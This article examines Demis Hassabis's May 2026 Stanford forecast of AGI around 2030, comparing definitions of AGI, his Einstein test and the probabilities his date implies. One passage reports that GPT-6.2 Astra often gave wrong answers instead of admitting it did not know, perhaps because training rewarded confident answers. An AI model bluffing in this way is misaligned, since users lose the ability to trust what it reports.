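# Demis Hassabis's 2026 Stanford talk and his forecast of AGI around 2030

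## What Hassabis said at Stanford in May 2026

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models. On 22 May 2026, in a conversation at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business, he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive around 2030, plus or minus a year. He uses the term to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. He expected AGI to bring "a new human era" and called for regulation that could change as quickly as the technology.

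Hassabis was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, one of a handful of frontier labs, which are companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI and Anthropic are two others. His position matters in weighing the forecast because he could see work in progress that outsiders could not, but his company also competes for customers, staff and investors, and confidence about AGI helps it attract all three. Hassabis made a similar point about his competitors at Stanford, suggesting that some of the industry's public messages might be motivated by the wish to raise money.

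### Hassabis and DeepMind

Hassabis was a child chess prodigy. He worked in the video games industry in the 1990s, studied at Cambridge and later turned to neuroscience. His doctoral research showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential to memory, had also lost the ability to imagine scenes. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in 2023, according to Fast Company Middle East. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

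On 5 August 2026, less than three months after the talk, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. At the time, Google's next flagship model was months late and its Gemini team had lost several senior people. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close. His new job centres on AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI, and he planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

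### The event and its date

The business school's AI initiative and Stanford's medical school hosted the conversation. Jonathan Levin, the university's president, asked most of the questions, and three students asked one each towards the end. The school released the recording as a podcast on 18 June, with an article by McDowell (2026) and a software-generated transcript that an editor had lightly corrected.

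Accounts differ on the date of the talk, but there is good evidence for 22 May. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026) went online at 12:23 a.m. on Friday 29 May and put the event on "last Friday", which must mean the 22nd. Levin also asked Hassabis about a remark from a Google event "earlier this week". That event was Google I/O, the company's developer conference, where Hassabis had spoken on Tuesday 19 May. Particle.news' *DeepMind Chief Says AGI Could Arrive Around 2030 and Urges Rapid Preparation* dates the talk to early June.

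The talk probably became associated with July because Hassabis published an essay on 14 July that repeated the forecast and set out a plan for regulation. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* covered that essay, which was separate from the Stanford conversation.

### From Pong to proteins

Much of the first half of the conversation covered DeepMind's history. Hassabis recalled pitching the company to British venture capitalists in 2010 with a business plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He meant building AGI and then applying it, above all, to the large open questions in science and medicine.

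DeepMind's researchers began with Atari video games from the 1970s, which gave them a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems. Their program received only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, not the ball's position or speed. It combined deep learning, which finds patterns in raw data, with reinforcement learning, which improves a system's decisions by rewarding good results. For months the program could not win a single point at Pong, the simplest of the games. DeepMind had raised only a couple of million dollars, the money was running out, and Hassabis wondered whether he had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and before long it was winning whole games. Hassabis concluded that once an AI method works at all, researchers can usually find ways to make it work much better.

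AlphaGo applied similar ideas to a harder game. Traditional chess programs search through enormous numbers of moves using handwritten rules of thumb. That approach had failed at Go, where every piece has the same value and strong players rely on a feel for patterns. AlphaGo learned the patterns and used them to direct its search towards promising moves. It also found strategies that human players had missed, and Hassabis took this as the signal to turn to science.

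Hassabis saw protein folding as the same kind of problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the number of possible shapes is even larger than the number of possible games of Go. Over some fifty years, laboratories had worked out structures for about 150,000 of the roughly 200 million known proteins. AlphaFold learned from those examples and could then predict a structure in seconds. DeepMind put predictions for all 200 million in a free public database, which Hassabis said three million researchers in 190 countries now use. He told Levin that giving the results away had been an easy decision, partly because AlphaFold itself had depended on public data.

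This strong record explains some of his confidence. But each of these problems had a clear measure of success, such as a game score or a known protein structure, and AGI has no single measure like that.

### The forecast

Levin then turned to the remark that had put Hassabis in the news. Three days earlier, Hassabis had closed Google's conference by saying that humanity stood in "the foothills of the singularity". Writers on AI have traditionally used "singularity" to mean a runaway growth of machine intelligence. Hassabis used the word more loosely, explaining that AGI is the technology and the singularity is the period around its arrival, a change so large that it would amount to a new era for humanity.

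Hassabis gave the date in the middle of this explanation. The automatic transcript has "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which means the year 2030, not twenty or thirty years. He had just said that AGI was only a few years away, and he told Fast Company Middle East that he expected it in 2030, "either plus or minus a year". In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), an interview he gave after the Google conference, he still broadly expected 2030 but saw 2029 as a possibility. By October he had moved his forecast up to 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026).

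He said this in 2026 mainly because of the progress of agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with tools instead of only answering questions. He told Levin that agents had become useful in people's daily work that year, and that several developments he had thought were further off were arriving together. He added that "foothills" meant a beginning, with much work still to do.

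Hassabis chose the phrase deliberately. He told Semafor that he and his colleagues had debated whether to end the conference with it, and he admitted to Axios that he had picked somewhat provocative terms to make governments, economists and the public prepare more urgently. He gave Levin much the same reason, saying that society does not have long to get ready. So the slogan was partly advocacy. The same is not true of the date, since he gave it in similar terms to several interviewers that month.

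### Public concern and the size of the change

Levin observed that American surveys show a very negative view of AI and asked what Hassabis made of it. Hassabis said that the public was right to be concerned and that he shared several of the worries. He then made his best-known comparison, that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and would arrive ten times faster, over about a decade instead of a century. He multiplied the two figures to get a hundredfold change and said even that was probably an underestimate. He did not say what "impact" measures, so the number only indicates how large he thinks the change will be.

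Hassabis expected enormous benefits, especially in medicine, and said he would worry far more about disease, climate and energy if nothing like AI were on the way. But he thought the industry was to blame for some of the hostility. He thought some of his peers spoke with far too much certainty when the outcome was still open. That complaint is odd given that his own forecast has a margin of one year, although he seems to have meant uncertainty about what AGI will do to society more than about when it will come. He also wanted companies to cure cancer instead of just talking about it, and said there should have been twenty AlphaFolds by now.

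Hassabis returned several times to the question of who would benefit. He argued that it would be wrong for the gains to go to a few companies or nations, and that technologists could not work out the alternative alone. He particularly criticized economists, and was astonished that many of them still asked where AI was showing up in the growth figures when he thought they should be designing an economic system for a world without scarcity.

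### The race and the call for regulation

For years Hassabis had said that frontier labs should sometimes hold back technology that might be dangerous. Levin asked whether he still expected them to regulate themselves now that they were competing at such speed. Hassabis replied that the technology had gone better than he had imagined twenty years earlier, but the conditions around it were far from ideal.

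Hassabis said that, ideally, researchers would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory where scientists from many countries work together. The best minds would have checked each other's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking the next. AGI might have come ten years later, but researchers could have turned parts of the work into specialised tools like AlphaFold along the way, so society would not have had to wait for the benefits.

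Chatbots ended that hope. Hassabis had not expected transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to work so well on language alone. Their success turned AI into a commercial product that companies could improve with more engineering and money. He said this led to perhaps the fiercest competition ever in any industry, along with a second race between the United States and China.

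He described the labs as caught in a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in game theory where two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Suppose two labs could each spend six extra months testing a new model. If both do, neither falls behind and everyone is safer. But a lab that skips the tests will overtake a rival that runs them and keep up with one that doesn't. Each lab therefore has a reason to skip them, even if their leaders would prefer that neither did. Hassabis said that lab leaders do discuss safety with each other and that none of them wants a catastrophe, but he still thought some form of government involvement was urgently needed.

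Hassabis thought AI was difficult to regulate because it changes every week and regulation moves slowly. He believed a rule written two years ago would almost certainly have addressed the wrong thing, and that leading scientists still could not agree on a short list of necessary checks. He wanted light rules that regulators could adapt quickly as the real risks became clearer, probably with information from the leading labs, since they see new developments first. That would give the labs some influence over their own regulation, a problem he did not discuss on stage. He also did not propose an agency or any legal powers. He said he would probably talk about his ideas later in the year, and the July essay followed.

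The Stanford Daily reported further remarks that are missing from the published transcript. Hassabis spoke of periodic independent evaluations of what models can do, alongside the existing rules for sectors such as driving and medicine. He asked supporters of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, how they would deal with "bad actors". He also called for more international coordination on regulation within the next five to ten years, which extends well past his forecast of AGI around 2030.

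### The closing questions

A business student asked how the benefits of AI could reach Africa and other poorer regions. Hassabis pointed to AlphaFold, which lets researchers on neglected diseases skip years of laboratory work and go straight to developing drugs. He hoped Isomorphic Labs could eventually make drug discovery so cheap that the company could look for some cures without needing a financial return. Another student asked about AI's wider effects on society. Hassabis said the economic questions would be hard and the philosophical ones, about meaning and purpose, even harder.

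Levin ended by asking what Hassabis would study if he were a student again. Hassabis recommended mathematics, computer science and the other sciences to those already drawn to them, because people who understand how AI tools work will get more out of them for at least the next ten years. He evidently expects human expertise to stay valuable for some time after AGI arrives.

The last student to ask a question wanted to know what AI should leave alone, and Hassabis chose consciousness. He did not think current systems were conscious, though he acknowledged that others disagree, and he believed that intelligence and consciousness can exist separately. He advised building intelligent tools first, using them to help define consciousness more rigorously, and only then letting society decide whether to create machines that at least seem conscious. He said the first step would be challenging enough,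 because such a tool would already be AGI.

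## What Hassabis means by AGI

People who work on AI use the term AGI for different things, so a forecast date means little without a definition. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis defined AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". The word "all" makes this a strict standard, and a program that outdid every living mathematician but could not learn an unfamiliar job would not meet it.

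In a talk at the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February 2026, Hassabis said he has used the same definition since he started working on AI 20 to 30 years ago. According to IISc's transcript, *FIRESIDE CHAT*, he chose the brain as his standard because it is the only general intelligence that we know exists, and therefore the only proof that one is possible. He studied neuroscience partly to understand it better.

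### What the definition requires

At Stanford, Hassabis gave a more theoretical account of "general", which appears in McDowell's transcript. He compared the mind to a Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any calculation that follows definite steps if it has enough time and memory. Hassabis thinks human minds are approximately like this, which is how they managed to build modern civilisation, and he expects AI systems to be just as general. But an ordinary laptop is also general in this sense, apart from the limits of its memory, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent. The definition of AGI therefore has to depend on what a system actually does, which Hassabis has described fairly specifically in interviews.

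Hassabis wants AGI to keep learning. In an interview published by CMSWire, he said that "general" means general learning, the ability to acquire new knowledge in any domain, and he called learning "synonymous with intelligence". Today's language models fall short because their parameters, the billions of numbers that determine their answers, stay fixed after training. A model can search the web or read notes from an earlier conversation, but doing so does not change its parameters. The interviewer called this limitation a "goldfish brain". Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and Hassabis said DeepMind was working hard on it.

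He also wants AGI to be consistent. At the Indian Institute of Science he complained that models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, but still fail at fairly simple problems worded in a certain way. He called this "jagged intelligence". Mathrubhumi reported him making the same complaint at a summit in Delhi that month. Jaggedness matters because a system's success at hard tasks doesn't show that it can do easy ones. If an accountant handles a difficult merger well, her employer can safely assume that she can add up a column of figures, but with a jagged system the employer has to check the easy work as well.

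The hardest requirement for AGI is original thought. Hassabis said in India that scientific taste, a feel for which questions are worth asking, separates great scientists from good ones and is probably the hardest thing for a machine to mimic. He suspected that AI systems would need to run their own experiments to develop it, as doctoral students do.

In February he also listed long-term planning among the things models were bad at. Of the weaknesses he listed, this one has become outdated fastest, since agents improved a great deal during the year. According to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an October profile of Hassabis in The Wall Street Journal, he still said that consistent thinking and original ideas would set AGI apart from existing models.

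### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed a test for original thought. Developers would train a model only on what people knew before one of Albert Einstein's discoveries, then see whether the model could make the discovery itself. He has long drawn a similar distinction between a program that can play Go at world champion level and one that could have invented the game.

Reports of the Einstein test differ. In IISc's transcript, Hassabis suggests a cut-off of 1911 and asks whether the model could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. (The transcript dates the theory to 1950, an obvious slip for 1915.) Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, gave the same version in October. InternetUA, describing the same Wall Street Journal profile, gave a cut-off of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese article, dated the 1901 version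 to February. Hassabis may have used both versions on different occasions, but in his recorded remarks from February he used 1911 and general relativity.

The two versions test somewhat different things. A model with a 1901 cut-off would have to produce several separate breakthroughs, because Einstein's 1905 papers explained the photoelectric effect and the jittering of tiny particles in water, introduced special relativity and led to E = mc². With a 1911 cut-off, the model could read those papers and Einstein's first steps towards general relativity. He had realised in 1907 that a person in a closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration, and in 1911 he predicted that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had also worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades earlier. The model would still have to see that gravity is the curvature of space and time and find the equations that connect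 this curvature to matter and energy, which took Einstein until November 1915.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses general relativity to argue that current language models lack the kind of reasoning that such a discovery needs. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes abduction, which invents a new explanation, from induction, which finds patterns in data, and deduction, which derives consequences from premises. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. Einstein had too few observations to arrive at general relativity just by finding patterns in them.

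Zahavy wrote in January 2026, before AI's biggest mathematical results of the year. Those results support what he said about deduction, but they are weaker evidence about abduction, because in the most famous cases people had already posed the question. Bernhard Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, for example, and AI systems helped prove it in November 2026. But a proof that difficult may need new concepts as well as long chains of logic, so the boundary between deduction and invention is probably less sharp than Zahavy's scheme implies.

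The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a model might fail because it had too little training data. Even a few later documents in the training data could reveal the answer. The person asking the questions could also reveal it, since anyone who asks whether gravity might be a form of curvature has already supplied the main idea.

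The test also doesn't match the definition. Almost no human could have discovered general relativity, so a system could equal an ordinary person at everything and still fail. A system built only for physics might pass and be useless at everything else. The test makes sense only if "the brain" in Hassabis's definition means the best that any human brain has achieved. He seemed to mean this in February, when he said AGI would have to be able to do everything humans can do with the brain's architecture. On that reading, AGI would combine the talents of the greatest people in every field, and many researchers would call such a system superintelligent. His forecast of around 2030 would then be considerably bolder than predicting a machine as capable as a typical adult by that date.

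### Four other definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). A system could meet this standard without any talent for scientific discovery, since few jobs require it. It could also have serious weaknesses, as long as they affected only a minority of work. The definition leaves open whether physical jobs such as nursing and bricklaying count, and who would measure performance.

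*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. A system can be narrow or general, and its performance can reach one of five levels. "Emerging" means roughly as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems match at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. The paper classed AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI, which would match a typical skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, came closest to what people had usually meant by AGI.

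*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws on a standard psychological theory of human abilities to divide cognition into ten parts: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them accurately, vision, hearing and speed. Each part contributes up to ten points out of a hundred, so even superhuman mathematics cannot make up for a poor memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored just under 60. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

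Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which also lists ten abilities, though its list differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking, including awareness of what it does not know.

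Burnell and colleagues propose giving AI systems and people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then calculating what share of the people the system outperforms on each of ten abilities. Reporting the ten results separately would show weaknesses that an average could hide. A system above the human median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but even then Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

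It makes a large difference which people a system is compared with. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, while Morris and colleagues use people who have the relevant skill. Most adults cannot read Japanese, so a clumsy program for translating Japanese contracts into English would easily beat the median of the first group, but it would lose to the median professional translator.

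Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, co-wrote the paper, but its framework does not test for the originality that Hassabis emphasises. Burnell and colleagues do not list creativity as a separate ability because people disagree about how to define and measure it, though they include some of its components, such as generating many different ideas. A system could therefore have an excellent profile and still fail the Einstein test.

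### How the systems of late 2026 measure up

The best systems of late 2026 combine extraordinary strengths with some basic weaknesses. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled a question about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to answer for more than 160 years. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer a factual question correctly, 59% of the time it had given a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know.

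| Definition | What it requires | Systems of late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | All the brain's cognitive abilities, used consistently and with originality | Fail | Uneven reliability and little lasting learning after training |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Undecided | The answer depends on whether physical work counts |
| *Levels of AGI* | A level of performance across a wide range of tasks | Meet "Emerging"; "Competent" undecided | Strong results on many tasks, but no full comparison with skilled adults |
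| *A Definition of AGI* | The level of a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | Fail | Storing lasting memories remains a weakness |
| Burnell and colleagues | A profile of ten abilities, with no official pass mark | Undecided | Several abilities lack good tests |

The two failures in the table are fairly secure because both definitions require every ability, so one clear gap is enough. The OpenAI entry is undecided because its charter can be read in two ways. If it covers all paid work, AI systems still fail, since they do not outperform people at most physical jobs. If it covers only work done on a computer, the answer is debatable. The DeepMind entry is undecided because evidence is missing. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a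 public competition to create new tests.

Astra's guessing looks like a failure of metacognition, but the figure alone cannot establish that. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. Astra may be unable to detect when its answer is likely to be wrong, or it may detect this and answer anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded confident answers. Different training might fix the second problem without making the model more intelligent. Researchers would also need to give people the same questions, since people bluff too. The distinction matters less under Hassabis's definition, because he asks for a system that exhibits the brain's abilities, and a model that detects its likely errors but answers anyway does not exhibit that ability.

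### Claims that AGI has already arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

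Brockman was more tentative when reporters pressed him. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" after a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Such a declaration once had contractual consequences under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer did. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, which OpenAI could now use without consequences. That seems a fair criticism of the announcement, because Brockman did not show that Astra met the standard in OpenAI's own charter, and evidence cannot confirm or refute a "spiritual concept".

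Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also said that month that he thought AGI had arrived. According to 程, he then added that thousands of AI agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia by themselves. Huang evidently had a much lower standard in mind than Hassabis does, since human brains are capable of building such a company.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a more careful argument that AGI has already arrived. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had specifically trained them to do. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 Scientific American article by Musser, explains the reasoning. Generality is separate from skill, so the first large language models could be general even though they were clumsy, unlike a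 pocket calculator, which is superhuman only at a narrow task. Predicting the next word of any text requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that learns to do it well acquires an open-ended range of abilities. On this view, AGI arrived when machines learned language, and progress since then has consisted of improvements to it.

Other pioneers disagree. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. It should be more compact than a human being, read far less and still learn and reason much better. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, had tried Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. He thought it still lacked a creative spark. Goertzel's complaint is close to Hassabis's demand for originality. Bach's standard is stricter than Hassabis's, because a system could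 have all the brain's abilities and still need far more data than a person to acquire them.

The term's history explains some of this confusion. According to Burnell and colleagues, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain. Legg coined it independently in 2001 as the title for a book that Goertzel was editing. That book described systems that understand and control themselves to a reasonable degree and can learn to solve problems that were unknown when the systems were built. It did not require these systems to be as capable as people.

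Since then, some people have loosened the meaning of AGI and others have made it more demanding. Brockman made the term vague enough to cover a product launch. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many others now use it to mean superintelligence, or a machine with a soul. Hassabis's Einstein test is one of the more demanding definitions because it requires both generality and the highest level of human achievement.

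Hassabis evidently does not accept that AGI is here, since in October he still placed it two or three years away. As the chairman of a rival laboratory, he has an interest in denying OpenAI the achievement. But he had stated his definition and the Einstein test months before Astra's release, so he did not raise his standard in response. He and Brockman could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The fair way to judge Hassabis's forecast is by his own standard, so a system that meets only OpenAI's would not prove him right.

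### Intelligence without consciousness

Hassabis's definition of AGI covers cognitive abilities but not consciousness. At Stanford he said that intelligence and consciousness are "dissociable", a term neuroscientists use for capacities that can exist separately. They often find such separations in patients with brain damage. Musser mentions people who have lost language but can still do mathematics or play chess. Hassabis similarly thinks a machine could have every cognitive ability without any inner experience.

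If that is right, designers can choose whether to make AGI conscious, which is why Hassabis could advise building tools first. He called the later step, to conscious machines, "the second Rubicon", after the river Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, committing himself to civil war. The first Rubicon is AGI itself. Hassabis regards each step as enormous for humanity and thinks it would be a mistake to take both at once.

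Building tools first also has practical advantages. Philosophers and neuroscientists have not yet agreed on what it means for something to be conscious, and a better definition would give researchers something to test machines against. Waiting would also leave society free to build conscious machines later, whereas once it had built them, it may owe them something and could not simply reverse the decision.

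The plan works only if intelligence and consciousness are separable, which Hassabis offered as his opinion, without much argument. The brain, his only example of general intelligence, has both. Some scientific theories also tie consciousness closely to cognitive functions. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes its content available to many processes at once. Higher-order theories explain consciousness through the mind's awareness of its own states, which resembles the metacognition on DeepMind's list. If one of these theories is correct, engineers who reproduce all the brain's cognitive abilities might create a conscious machine unintentionally, and society would cross both Rubicons together. Other theories connect consciousness to living bodies, and they fit his view much better. He thinks the question is still poorly defined, so he has little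 basis for confidence that the two steps will stay separate.

Hassabis spoke of machines that "at least seem" conscious, and companies can already influence how conscious their products seem. He remarked that users of the leading chatbots can probably notice the developers' differing opinions on the subject. Product designers therefore already make part of the decision that he wants to leave to society, and he did not say how society would make it.

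The Stanford Daily reported that Hassabis had no desire for an AI friend and considered empathy, mentorship and the inspiring part of teaching to be uniquely human work. He said an AI tutor might get a student 80% of the way on knowledge but could not replace the human element. If empathy is just a skill, calling it uniquely human is hard to reconcile with his definition of AGI. Burnell and colleagues include social cognition among the abilities AGI should have, so such a system ought to notice when a student is discouraged and respond well. Hassabis may be thinking of the student's knowledge that the teacher cares, which a machine without feelings could not provide however well it taught.

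## What "2030, plus or minus a year" claims

At Stanford, Hassabis gave a best guess for when AGI will arrive, 2030, and a range, 2029 to 2031. He did not give a probability, such as a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, so his audience could not tell how surprised he would be if 2031 ended without it.

"Plus or minus" doesn't imply a specific probability, because people use the phrase in different ways. A pollster who reports 52%, plus or minus three points, usually means a 95% interval. A physicist often means one standard deviation, which covers about 68% of cases. A friend who promises to arrive at eight, plus or minus ten minutes, hasn't worked out a percentage. Hassabis gave his date in passing and probably used the phrase much as the friend would.

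Hassabis seems to have something more exact in mind than "2030, plus or minus a year". On the 20VC podcast in April 2026, he said he had a probability distribution over the possible dates, meaning a chance of AGI arriving in each year. He did not describe the distribution, so anyone who wants to test the forecast has to reconstruct it.

### Turning the phrase into probabilities

The simplest reading of the forecast is a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the middle of 2030 with a standard deviation of one year. The centre is the best guess, and the standard deviation measures how far the outcome is likely to fall from it. About 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its centre, so AGI would have a 68% chance of arriving between mid-2029 and mid-2031. The other 32% is split equally between earlier and later dates, so the chance of AGI would be 16% by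 mid-2029, 50% by mid-2030 and 84% by mid-2031.

The result depends heavily on how confident Hassabis is in his range:

| Confidence in the range | Standard deviation | AGI by mid-2029 | AGI by mid-2031 | AGI by mid-2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 years | 25% | 75% | 98% |
| 68% | 1 year | 16% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.6 years | 5% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The last column suggests that a bell curve is the wrong shape, because it is symmetrical and the risks to this forecast are not. When Hassabis spoke, AGI could arrive at most about four years before his best guess, but one hard research problem could delay it by decades. A realistic forecast would therefore have a long tail of later dates. Axios (2026) called 2030 his "central estimate", which is ambiguous when the distribution has a long tail. The most likely year could be 2030 while the median, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance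 of arriving, is 2032 or later.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030, as Caparas (2026) reported in *In Davos, Demis Hassabis bets 50/50 AGI arrives in five years*. This is a much weaker claim than the Stanford forecast because it commits him to almost nothing about later years. One person who accepts it might put the chance at 84% by mid-2031, while another might put it at 55% by then and think there is a one in three chance that AGI will take until after 2050. The difference would matter to a government deciding how urgently to prepare. Between January and May, Hassabis either became more confident or spoke more loosely, and his public remarks do not show which.

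### Scoring the forecast

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible.

On the one-year reading, Hassabis gives AGI an 84% chance of arriving by mid-2031. If it does, he scores (0.84 − 1)², or about 0.026, and if it doesn't, 0.84², or about 0.71. The Davos forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so its score can't be very good or very bad.

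Exaggerating also worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If she believes the chance is 60% and says so, she can expect an average score of 0.24. If she says 84% instead, she can expect about 0.30, which is worse. In general, someone who believes a probability q but states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. A single result still proves little, since a forecaster whose 84% predictions are perfectly calibrated will miss about one in six of them.

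Applying the rule to Hassabis requires agreement on what counts as AGI. A judge who accepted Brockman's suggestion about GPT-6 Astra would conclude that AGI came before mid-2031 and give Hassabis 0.026 for that date. The same judge would give him 0.71 for his implied 16% by mid-2029, because he had thought AGI unlikely by then. A judge who insisted on the Einstein test might find no AGI in 2031, and the two scores would swap. Even passing that test might not be enough, since InternetUA describes it as only one of his criteria. The deadline is also vague. If Hassabis meant whole calendar years, his range runs from January 2029 to December 2031, which is three years instead of two.

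### His dates since 2010

Hassabis traces his forecast to DeepMind's first year. On the April podcast, he recalled that Shane Legg had extrapolated growth in computing power and progress in algorithms and concluded that AGI would take about 20 years. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him on that prediction: "I think we're pretty much on track."

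His public statements in between varied more. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that he told a Wall Street Journal conference that AGI might be a few years away, perhaps within a decade. In early 2025, he expected its first forms in five to ten years and said that "quite a lot of research work" remained, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*. That May, he appeared on stage with Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) reported that both men expected AGI around 2030. A few weeks later, he again gave the longer range, telling Wired there was a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, as quoted in Wilkins (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*.

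Hassabis named no year in two of his most prominent statements of 2026, the July essay on regulation and the August message to staff about giving up his job as chief executive. Google published the August message with one from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*).

| Date | Forecast | Implied arrival | Years remaining | Source |
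|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 20 years | About 2030 | 20 | The Decoder |
| May 2023 | A few years, maybe within a decade | By 2033 | Up to 10 | Fortune |
| Early 2025 | First forms in 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 | 5 to 10 | The Decoder |
| May 2025 | Around 2030 | About 2030 | About 5 | Axios |
| June 2025 | 50% chance within 5 to 10 years | Even odds by some date from 2030 to 2035 | 5 to 10 | Wilkins |
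| January 2026 | 50% chance by 2030 | Even odds by 2030 | Up to 5 | Caparas |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By April 2031 | Up to 5 | The Decoder |
| May 2026, after Google I/O | Broadly 2030, possibly 2029 | About 2030 | About 4 | Axios |
| 22 May 2026, Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | 3 to 5 | McDowell |
| July 2026 | "Probably only a few short years away" | No date | "A few" | Hassabis |
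| August 2026 | "Close at hand" | No date | Not stated | Pichai and Hassabis |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | 2 to 3 | Kanchwala |

When asked in April whether his expectations had changed since 2010, Hassabis said "not really". The forecasts in the table only partly support this. In early 2025 he gave a range of five to ten years, which made 2030 the earliest date and 2032 or 2033 the midpoint. By May 2026, the midpoint was 2030. He may have been adding a safety margin in 2025, since he also named 2030 that spring, but a listener who heard only the longer range would have thought AGI was considerably further away.

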